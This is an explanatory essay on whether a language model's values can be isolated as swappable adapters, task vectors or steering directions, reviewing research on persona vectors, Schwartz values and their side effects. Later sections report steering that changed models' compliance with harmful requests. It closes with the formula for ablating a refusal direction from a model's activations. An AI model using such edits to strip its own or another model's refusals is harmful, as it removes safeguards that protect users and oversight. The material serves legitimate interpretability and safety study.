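# Can a language model's values be packaged as separate, swappable parts?

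## What it would mean for values to be a separate part of a model

A large language model tends to refuse some requests, favor some answers over others and give some considerations more weight than others. These measurable tendencies are its value-related behavior. Developers normally train one set of tendencies into a model, and every user gets that set. A developer could instead put them in a separate component, called a value module, that an operator could add, remove, replace or combine with other modules without changing the rest of the model.

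Suppose a company provides a language model to two communities. A network of churches wants advice that gives weight to tradition and family duty, and a students' union wants advice that gives weight to independence. A member of each asks whether to take a job far from an ageing parent. The company could train a complete model for each community, or it could answer both questions with one large model kept in memory, attaching a different small file for each community.

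Part of this is already routine. A single server can hold many such files in memory and answer with all of them at once, as John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab notes in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Researchers have also started putting values into these files. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) trains one file for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values such as security, tradition and benevolence in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In the paper's sample of 10,000 opening requests from real chats, a quarter of those seeking personal advice contained a conflict between values, which gives some idea of how often such files would matter.

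The files exist and can be loaded. It is harder to determine whether a file contains a value in any useful sense, and doing so first requires some additional concepts.

### Weights, activations and adapters

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables, or matrices. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. When a user types a question, the program turns each piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector, perhaps 4,096 long) and multiplies it by one matrix after another, with simple non-linear steps in between. The intermediate vectors, called internal activations, exist only while the model runs and vary with the input. An engineer can therefore add a module either by changing the weights or by adding a fixed vector, called an activation direction, to the activations.

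Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a model that continues text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The base model is the model a module attaches to. It can be pretrained only or also instruction-tuned, and the difference matters because instruction tuning gives a model strong leanings before a module is attached.

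Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each variant is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets the strength. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16. Then $A$ squeezes the incoming 4,096 numbers down to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096, which the model adds to what $W$ alone would have produced. Everything the adapter does at this point in the network has to fit through that 16-number bottleneck.

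$A$ and $B$ hold 16 × 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the 16.8 million in $W$. Hu and colleagues used an even lower rank and adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, which shrank the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred variants then takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

Training starts with $B$ set to zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. To switch tasks, the operator subtracts $BA$ and adds another pair, $B'A'$. Schulman found that adapters, despite their small size, match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and fall behind only when the data exceed what the adapter can hold. An adapter probably has enough capacity for a few thousand examples of valued and disvalued answers.

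A more general object covers full fine-tuning as well. Write $\theta$ for the complete list of a model's weights. The task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of treating this difference, the task vector $\tau$, as an object that one can scale and add to any model with the same architecture. The edited model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and a negative $\alpha$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. One can also add several task vectors together or use them to form analogies. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) describes building a vector for an unseen task by adding the difference between two task vectors to the vector for a related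 task. An adapter is a special case, since $\gamma BA$ is the task vector for the matrix the adapter modifies.

All of this arithmetic on the weights is exact. But because the model has non-linear steps, adding half of $\tau$ need not produce half of the change in behavior, and adding two vectors need not produce the sum of their effects. A swappable file gives an operator control over the weights, but the communities in the example care about the model's behavior.

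### Five tests for a value module

What would a module have to do to deserve the name? Five requirements cover most of what people hope for.

- Isolation: adding the module changes the target behavior and leaves other behavior alone. A tradition module that also makes the model worse at arithmetic, or readier to help with a crime, fails.
- Composition: when an operator loads two modules, their joint effect is predictable from what each does alone. The usual failure is interference, where one module's presence changes another's effect.
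- Durability: the module keeps its effect after somebody trains the model further on something else.
- Removability: taking the module out restores the earlier behavior.
- Portability: the module works on a model other than the one it came from.

A module can pass one of these tests and fail another. An adapter on an otherwise untouched model passes removability, since subtracting $\gamma BA$ restores the old weights exactly (up to rounding). It can still fail isolation. If the training examples of traditional advice also happened to be longer, more formal and more deferential, the adapter will have picked up those features too.

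Later training also means that $\tau$ may no longer be cleanly removable. Suppose a developer adds $\tau$ and then trains the model on customer service, which moves the weights by a further amount $\sigma$. Subtracting $\tau$ now leaves $\theta_{\text{base}} + \sigma$. But training produced $\sigma$ with $\tau$ in place, and nobody has run the model with $\sigma$ alone. The developer would have to test it to find out whether it behaves like the original model with customer service skills added.

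### How researchers measure a model's values

All five tests turn on what a module does to a model's behavior, so each depends on an instrument. There are three common kinds.

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure values. Psychologists wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire for people. It has forty short descriptions of a person and what that person finds important, and respondents rate how much each person is like them from 1 to 6. Averaging the ratings for each of the ten Schwartz values gives a score for that value.

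Researchers can instead collect open-ended answers and have a judge, usually another language model, label the values in them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this with 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found 3,307 distinct labels, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. The team defined a value by observable patterns in the responses and made no claim about properties inside the model.

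The remaining kind is a choice between options. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions that express different values, and the score for a value depends on how often the model picks the action that expresses it.

These instruments give different results. Across ten models, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices in the Reddit scenarios averaged only 0.32. People show a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.41 for the 47 who did both. Each correlation is based on only ten values, and the ten models made almost identical choices, so the exact figure is unreliable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), also found a mismatch, using a different design. Ten recent models filled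 in the questionnaire and then answered openly worded dilemmas. In the dilemmas, all ten gave tradition and benevolence a higher relative priority than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity a lower one.

Questionnaire scores can even run opposite to behavior. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) paired a questionnaire on sexism with the writing of reference letters, and one on racism with advice on where to rent a home. Among 17 models, those that scored higher for prejudice on the questionnaire tended to show less of it in the task. Asking a model directly how it would behave works no better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior on nine evaluations and found a correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models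 saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did as well, at 0.28.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, offer the most specific explanation of why a model's questionnaire score might change while its behavior doesn't. The wording of questionnaire items makes it obvious what they test, so a model that reads "has a forgiving nature" can recognize the trait and give the socially approved rating. To check this, the team showed models an item next to the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measures it. The models did well on questionnaire items (an F1 score of 0.69 to 0.83, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) and close to chance on realistic exchanges between users and assistants (0.09).

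The team then rewrote the questionnaire items to hide the cues. After instruction tuning, the target value explained 61% of the variation in a model's ratings on the original items, up from 42%. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at 45%. Training had apparently sharpened the response to recognizable items. With only four pairs of models, the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows how a value module made by fine-tuning could look successful on the standard questionnaire. Instruction tuning also shifted the values expressed in the realistic exchanges, but not the same values that shifted on the questionnaire.

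Prompts produce the same split between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models then rated themselves much more agreeable (regression coefficient 3.95), but their tendency to give way to a user's contrary opinion, which should rise with agreeableness, showed no statistically significant change (0.03).

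Interventions can change what a model does as well as what it says. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model played the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. Adding an activation direction for altruism raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55, more than half of what it had. Subtracting the direction did not make the model reliably selfish, and strong subtraction raised the gifts again. A questionnaire would not have revealed that a direction that increases a trait when added may not reduce it when subtracted.

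The right test for the two communities is one that measures the model's advice, because that is what their members will receive. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has a sensible design for this. It records a model's answer about which values it would encourage in a given scenario, the reply it writes to the user, and the reply it writes after explicit reasoning. A module that changes only the first of these would change how the model answers questions about its values but not the advice it gives.

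### What a survey of 106 models found

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far to map values across models. They gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Each item appeared in 625 different contexts, built by varying economic conditions, social norms, community risk and hierarchy over five levels each, for a total of roughly 150,000 queries per model. They took the probability of each possible answer, marked each item as counting for or against particular Schwartz values, and summed the results into ten scores.

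People were spread widely across the resulting space, while the models clustered at its edge. On the study's measure of distance, the two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from their nearest country. Most of the leading models were closest to a type of respondent who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, which describes about a tenth of the people surveyed.

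The answers still varied within this narrow region. Prompts about social norms shifted eight of the ten values, while universalism and benevolence barely changed overall. Step-by-step reasoning slightly raised hedonism and achievement. Instruction tuning shifted a model's centre in a direction that depended on the model family. The authors interpret the stable centre as a "latent and stable preference structure", but survey answers match conduct too poorly to support that conclusion. They list the reliance on human questionnaires and mostly English prompts among the study's limits.

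The comparison also depends on how similarity is measured. In the Reddit scenarios of Huang, Qin and colleagues, the average model's scores on the ten values had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's. Correlation reflects the order and spacing of the scores but not how extreme they are, whereas the survey study measured distance. The two studies also used different tasks. It can therefore be correct both that current models have roughly human values and that they lie outside the human range.

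Zhang, Chen and colleagues predicted the least intensive intervention that would shift each value in two small instruction-tuned models. They predicted that a prompt would be enough in twelve of the twenty cases, and all twelve predictions held on a second dataset. They predicted that only fine-tuning would work in five cases, but just one of those predictions held, and a prompt was enough in the other four. Whether a value was "deeply rooted" in the weights therefore depended on which test questions the researchers used.

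### Why behavior does not settle what the goal is

Better instruments would fix only some of this, for a reason that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a machine that watches a person and tries to work out what the person wants. The person's policy, $\pi$, gives the action they take in every situation. It is the product of a reward function $R$, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into actions, well or badly, so $p(R) = \pi$. The machine knows $\pi$ perfectly and has to infer $R$.

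Every reward function fits the person's behavior. For any $\pi$ and any $R$, a planner that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$ would produce that behavior. Less trivially, someone who keeps eating cake might like cake and plan well, or might hate cake and plan so badly that they pick the worst option every time. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

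Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must be enough to generate $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. The absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because one can write them down from $\pi$ with a line or two of extra code. The sensible pair, which separates what a person wants from the person's biases, contains more information and needs a longer program. Flipping both signs gives a pair about as complex as the sensible one. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has a settled definition of one. Still, a language designed to favor the right answer would already contain that answer. The observer needs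 an assumption about what people want or how they plan, which cannot come from observation alone.

The first of these results holds for any policy, including a language model's. Suppose an adapter makes a model recommend staying near the ageing parent more often. The model may now give more weight to family duty. Or it may give duty the same weight but predict worse consequences from leaving, or make a different prediction about what this user wants to hear. All three changes produce the same advice on the questions tested.

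Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, researchers can inspect a network's weights and activations, and this extra evidence may rule out some explanations of its behavior. But they still need an assumption, now about which internal pattern counts as the goal. They usually check it by changing the pattern and seeing whether some measured behavior changes.

Whether a file counts as a value module therefore depends on the chosen measurement. The claim "this file carries tradition" is incomplete because it doesn't specify one. A testable version is "this file raises the share of tradition-favoring choices on these scenarios and leaves those other scores unchanged," though results from another instrument might overturn it.

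### Many possible goals, one network

Philosophers of AI often defend the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent in the sense that a highly capable system could pursue almost any aim. The thesis does not by itself show that engineers can keep a model's capability and change its aim, though it makes this seem as simple as entering a new destination in a car's navigation system.

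The inference fails because the thesis is about which systems could exist. It would hold if there were two equally skilled networks, one generous and one selfish, each trained from scratch and sharing no weights. Whether a single trained network keeps its generosity separate from its skill depends on how training arranged its weights. A navigation system has a slot for the destination because an engineer built one. Pretraining and fine-tuning reward a network for its outputs, written $\pi$ above. Nothing in that process requires $p$ and $R$ to exist as separate parts, any more than you can tell from the number 12 whether someone made it from 3 × 4 or 2 × 6.

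Training might produce separate parts anyway, perhaps because a network that reuses the same skills for many purposes is easier to learn. A small adapter that works is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its 131,072 numbers only adjust a vector that then passes through billions of frozen weights, and those weights do nearly all the computation that turns the adjustment into a paragraph about duty to one's parents. The change is compact and stored in its own file, but the capacity to express the value was mostly in the base model already, possibly spread all over it.

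## Isolating one value as a direction or an adapter

If the base model can already write about duty to one's parents, a value module may only have to make it do so more often. The smallest module that could do this is an activation direction, which is a single vector. An adapter is larger and needs training, but its effect can vary with the input. Researchers have built both for single traits and values and measured what else changes.

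### Extracting a direction

The best-known method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. The paper applies it to character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), but the steps are the same for a value.

Suppose an engineer wants a direction for tradition. The engineer writes two system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The prompts are alike except that one tells the model to give great weight to tradition and the other tells it to give tradition none. The model answers the same questions under each prompt, and a second model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer expresses tradition.

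Meanwhile the engineer records the activations, one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer of the network. Write $a_t^\ell(r)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of answer $r$, and $\bar a^\ell(r)$ for its average over the whole answer. The direction is the difference between two means:

$$v^\ell = \underset{r\,\in\,\text{expressed}}{\text{mean}}\ \bar a^\ell(r)\;-\;\underset{r\,\in\,\text{not expressed}}{\text{mean}}\ \bar a^\ell(r)$$

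Features that both sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, cancel out. Features that differ between the sets stay in the vector, whether or not they have anything to do with tradition. To steer the model, the engineer replaces each activation at the chosen layer with

$$\tilde a_t^\ell = a_t^\ell + \alpha v^\ell$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait.

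Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, made directions for the ten Schwartz values and tested which layer and strength to use. They picked the layer with the best average score on the Portrait Values Questionnaire over ten strengths, which was in the middle of the network. They then set the strength $\alpha$ as high as they could while keeping the drop in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, below five points. This gave $\alpha = 4$ for the small instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rule allows some loss of general ability, so it doesn't require a value to be fully isolated.

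It also tunes the module on questionnaire ratings, the kind of measure that matches behavior worst. With these settings, steering in English raised the ratings by 1.86 or 2.44 points on a scale from 1 to 6, depending on how the team extracted the vector. When the model answered questionnaire items in its own words, a judge's scores rose by 1.03 or 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was 37% to 49% of the scale for ratings, but about 11% for answers in the model's own words.

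Questionnaire scores rose steadily with $\alpha$, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which judges open-ended answers across 50 behaviors, found that traits became more visible up to a moderate steering strength and then less visible. Coherence and relevance fell throughout as strength increased. Personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier than style or formatting.

The recipe also needs a model that sometimes expresses the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait for which the standard procedure found no direction, although a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model worked. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the trait. The paper suggests thinking of a model's traits as a map of what training has cultivated or suppressed, rather than as a row of sliders.

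### What else the direction changes

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran the unmodified *Persona vectors* extraction on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In the simplest use, they subtracted the vector for sycophancy or hallucination while the model was answering. Expression of these traits fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 40%.

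In preventative steering, a developer adds a vector during training and removes it afterwards. For example, if a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that would teach it to hallucinate, they add the hallucination vector so that the weights no longer need to change to produce that trait. Chen and Arditi recommend this method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU.

When Tang and colleagues raised the strength, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points. Hallucination fell only modestly and was still at least 70% in all three models at the highest strength. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded fell much more, from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. Most of that drop came at strengths where hallucination was still above 96%.

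These models became safer, but the sycophancy vector did not affect safety consistently. With it, Llama complied with more of the HarmBench requests (11.9%, up from 8.2%) but fewer of the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest. The larger Qwen model complied with more of the unsafe XSTest requests (59%, up from 42%), and its HarmBench score did not change.

The training data probably explain part of the hallucination result. Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after fine-tuning on hallucination examples without a vector, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on sycophancy examples, so the vector may mainly have prevented that increase in compliance. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, a vector meant for hallucination had a larger measured effect on refusal than on hallucination, and a developer who checked only hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have missed the effect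 on refusal.

### Training an adapter instead

A direction adds the same $\alpha v$ for every question, while an adapter adds $\gamma BAx$, which depends on $x$, the vector coming into the matrix. An adapter could therefore learn to favor tradition on questions about family and do almost nothing on arithmetic. It can also act in many layers at once.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* built both directions and adapters from pairs of answers to the same dilemmas, one strongly expressing a value and the other not. The directions were differences in activations between the answers. The adapters were trained with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one. Adapters combined with a prompt naming the values relevant to the question matched users' profiles best. Because that combination included a prompt,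 the result is only weak evidence of how much of the value is in the adapter. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer toward.

There is also a method in between. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert a direction into small weight changes without any training. For a component with weights $W$ and a direction $v$, the change is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\,\frac{(W^\top v)^\top}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}$$

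Multiplying this by an input $h$ gives a push along $v$ in proportion to $v^\top W h$, the amount the component was already writing in that direction. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens existing contributions, and $\lambda$ is zero for components whose average output is only weakly aligned with $v$. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, the edit beat the best ordinary steering by 9.8% on truthfulness. Edits for truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, while edits for shorter reasoning were spread over many layers. Some behaviors therefore seem to be more localized than others. Sun and colleagues did not test Schwartz values.

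### Beliefs learned from everyday reactions

The most detailed evidence on what an adapter contains comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained language models to hold beliefs about the self. These are not values in Schwartz's sense, but isolating them poses the same problem. They started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a core belief, such as that one is incapable, shapes how a person reacts to, copes with, remembers and explains events.

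Researchers used a language model to write about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, expressing each of six beliefs about oneself: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. For each of ten instruction-tuned models, they trained a separate rank-16 adapter on each set of reactions. They then tested the models on questions written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. On types of question absent from training, such as why an event happened, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

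The adapters also changed how the models responded to factual questions. On questions that both versions answered correctly, models trained on "incapable" assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that models trained on "capable" did. An operator who wanted a modest-sounding assistant could get one that says "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

The team repeated the training from different random seeds to see whether the change was reproducible, and compared the changes in activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In three models the similarity was 0.97–0.98, so the same examples led to nearly the same change each time. This consistency doesn't show that the change is specific to one belief, because all six adapters also learned to talk like a person in a counseling session, which would raise the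 similarity too.

Next, the team averaged the change in activations over twelve questions of the trained kind and added that average, as a direction, to a model without an adapter. The largest shifts on the other kinds of question were 30% to 60% as large as those from the adapters, with the best result in Llama-3.1-8B.

They also tried to remove the belief by splitting each adapter's weight change into a part common to all six beliefs, a part that separates negative beliefs from positive ones, and a remainder specific to the belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the specific part lowered the trained belief's share among replies of the same sign (negative or positive) from 51.1% to 44.8%. Chance would be 33.3%, so this removed about a third of the excess over chance. The reduction was about two fifths in Qwen3-8B and a fifth in Gemma-4-E4B. Removing the specific part of a different belief had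 almost no effect.

The results support a partly isolable belief because they fall between the extremes. If the belief had been entirely in one direction, adding that direction should have reproduced the whole shift. If it had been entirely in the specific part, removing that part should have brought the share down to chance. If it had no part of its own, removing another belief's part should have lowered the share as much. The belief may be more isolable than it appears here, since the direction acted at only one layer and the team estimated the specific part from adapters with other seeds, so some of what remained after removal could be estimation error.

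Models with the adapters still refused 94–100% of harmful requests, but the adapters did not cleanly isolate the trained belief. An adapter trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same events also made models choose "worthy" more often, by 14 to 24 points. In two of three models, it cut the rate at which the model suggested that distressed users seek help, by 33 and 23 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training a model to speak as a person. Much of the main effect also came from the adapter making certain kinds of sentence more likely regardless of the situation. After the team subtracted each reply's probability following the prompt "Say something", only 6.1 points of the Llama-3.1-8B shift remained, and what remained no longer favored the trained belief over others of the same sign.

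### Why one value is hard to move alone

A module free of all these impurities might still move several values, because values are connected in people. The order of Schwartz's circle is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighboring values share a motivation. For example, someone who seeks power tends to care about achievement, since both concern standing relative to others. Universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, is opposite power. The circle has four broad regions: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence.

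In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering directions reproduce this arrangement. They used a finer version of the theory with 20 values, which puts 18 degrees between neighbors. The predicted cosine similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18^\circ \times k)$, which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. They extracted a direction for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and compared the actual similarities with the predictions.

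In the pretrained-only version of Qwen3.5-9B, difference-of-means directions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the circle. A variant that first breaks the activations into sparser features reached 0.51, and the model's raw activations gave 0.22. Directions produced by optimizing a vector until the model picked the desired answers steered the target value about equally well, but showed no significant correlation with the circle (0.03 to 0.12). Two modules can therefore have similar effects on their target value but different effects on other values.

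The correlations were weaker after instruction tuning, at 0.24 for the difference of means and 0.33 for the sparse variant. Most operators would attach a module to an instruction-tuned model, so these figures are more relevant. Even 0.51 is a loose match. The 190 similarities all come from the same 20 vectors, so the paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality traits, with strongly negative cosine similarities between opposed traits.

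Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the model toward each value and tested it on the other 19. The methods that best reproduced the circle also had the most orderly side effects, strengthening compatible values and weakening opposed ones. These effects are relative, because the analysis first removed how strongly each direction affects values overall and how easily each value shifts overall. An operator who adds the raw vector also gets those general effects.

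### Two directions for the same value

The way a researcher elicits a value also affects the direction. Han, Lim and colleagues made two directions for each value from about 26,000 real user requests. For the "prompted" direction, a system prompt told the model to prioritize the value. For the "intrinsic" direction, the model answered without that prompt, and a judge sorted its answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not.

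The two directions for each value partly overlapped, and the team found the axis that each pair had most in common. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes, compared with 22% if the variance were spread evenly over the nine possible dimensions. In the plane of those two dimensions, the values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's four regions. The axes along which the two kinds of direction differed showed no circular arrangement, so the shared part appears to hold most of the value's content.

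Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one left a similar vector for each of the ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering along the mean of these vectors made models better at following unrelated instructions, such as using a particular grammatical gender in a translation. A direction made from paired prompts, as in *Persona vectors*, therefore probably contains some general tendency to follow instructions along with the trait. This may help explain why prompted directions steer more strongly. After the team removed what the two directions shared, the prompted one still raised English questionnaire scores by 1.31 points, compared with only 0.23 for the intrinsic one. Steering with the intrinsic directions produced more varied wording, while steering with the prompted ones produced more stock terms, such as "success" for achievement.

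### Side effect or meaning?

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear case of values changing together. The test uses answers to real requests for help or advice. People rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and the researchers kept an answer as a measure of a value if these ratings correlated with people's own scores on that value. They then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate the same answers after a system prompt told it which value it held. The study used prompts instead of a vector or adapter, but the question about side effects is the same. The table gives the change in each score under three of the ten prompts.

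| Value measured | Prompt: Power | Prompt: Tradition | Prompt: Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | +0.44 |
| Stimulation | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.36 |
| Hedonism | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| Achievement | +0.49 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| Power | +0.55 | −0.05 | −0.27 |
| Security | +0.47 | +0.57 | +1.08 |
| Conformity | +0.30 | +0.75 | +0.41 |
| Tradition | −0.35 | +0.70 | +0.21 |
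| Benevolence | −0.86 | −0.75 | +0.11 |
| Universalism | −1.10 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

Steering toward Power raised Achievement by 0.49 and lowered Universalism by 1.10, twice as much as it raised Power. The scoring may exaggerate the drop in Universalism because it subtracts the model's average rating from every score, so a general rise in ratings can make an unchanged value appear to fall. But the subtraction cannot affect the gap between two values, and the gap between Power and Universalism widened by 1.65 points. The link with Achievement is less certain, since one answer can count toward both values if people who hold either tend to agree with it.

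If values are priorities, as Schwartz holds, the fall in Universalism (−1.10) is part of the change the prompt was meant to produce, not a defect. Giving one priority more weight in a conflict means giving the other less. An adviser who supposedly cared more about power, but never recommended it at anyone's expense, would not have changed in any way that matters.

The circle describes tendencies across many people, which weakens this defense. A particular user may care a great deal about both power and universalism, and a module that always lowers universalism when it raises power would give that user a model with the priorities of a typical power-seeker. Testers can distinguish a changed priority from an unrequested change by including questions where only one of the values is at stake. A power module that lowers concern for strangers only when their welfare competes with status has changed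 a priority, but one that also does so when nobody's status is involved has changed something the operator did not ask for.

It is sometimes unclear whether an effect of steering is part of the value or a side effect. Han, Lim and colleagues steered a model playing text adventures toward Power, and both its power-seeking and its ethical violations increased. Power-seeking is what the value means. The ethical violations may be typical of people who crave power, but an operator could reasonably reject them.

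Other shifts in the table are defects by the theory's standard. The Benevolence prompt raised Benevolence by 0.11 and Security by 1.08. The Tradition prompt lowered Benevolence by 0.75, although the two values are neighbors on the circle. That drop would be a serious fault for the network of churches. Benevolence covers the welfare of people one is close to, so the model's answer about the ageing parent could give more weight to custom and less to the parent's welfare.

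### When a direction pushes the wrong way

All these effects are averages, which can hide many failures. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made difference-of-means directions for 36 behaviors of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behavior. Adding the direction made that answer *less* likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviors.

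More data would not have helped much, because for most behaviors a direction from 150 pairs of examples was already almost identical to one from 500. Braun also tried seven ways of prompting for each behavior, with and without instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. The resulting directions had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, partly because some came from different positions in the text, yet they worked about equally well on average. In the study of beliefs, the similarity between seeds was 0.97. Together, these results suggest that a fixed set of examples closely determines a direction but the name of a behavior does not, so an operator who asks for "the tradition direction" could get any of several quite different vectors.

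Two properties of the examples predicted success. One was agreement: each pair of examples gives its own difference in activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way as their average. The other was separation. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

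where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+^2$ are the mean and variance for examples that show the behavior, and $\mu_-$ and $\sigma_-^2$ those for examples that don't. Behaviors with a high $d'$ were easier to steer and had fewer questions that moved the wrong way. This makes sense, because adding one fixed vector can only work if the behavior calls for roughly the same change in every context.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* found instead that separation did not predict success. This may not conflict with Braun's result, because the paper measured separation by the trait scores of the positive and negative examples and judged success on open-ended answers. An operator can calculate both of Braun's measures before deploying a module, but neither replaces testing the advice the model will give.

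A push that varies with the input sometimes works better than a fixed one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes a separate strength for each activation, which clearly improved steering at a single layer but gave only a small advantage when steering at all layers. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) chose which three layers to steer for each question. This achieved 93% of the gain from an exhaustive search in one of their two models and 66% in the other. Yet two fixed sets of layers usually did as well or better once a classifier had predicted which answer fitted the trait. Much of the benefit came from choosing the right direction to push. For the churches, such a classifier would have to predict what tradition recommends in each case, so that knowledge would be in the classifier and not in the vector.

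## Whether safety behavior has its own place in the weights

Schwartz's values overlap, so a failure to isolate one of them may reflect the theory rather than the model. Safety behavior is easier to test. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, a tester can usually tell whether a model refused, and there are public pairs of models that differ mainly in this training. Whether refusal has its own location also matters to operators who only want to swap other values. The network of churches would want its tradition module to leave refusals unchanged, but Tang and colleagues found that even a vector for hallucination can change them a great deal.

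### A direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made the best-known case for a separate location. It computed a difference of means, as *Persona vectors* later did for traits, but between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Call the result $r$, and write $\hat r$ for the same vector scaled to length 1. To take the direction out of a model, the researchers replaced every activation $a$, at every layer and token, with

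$$a' = a - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top a)$$

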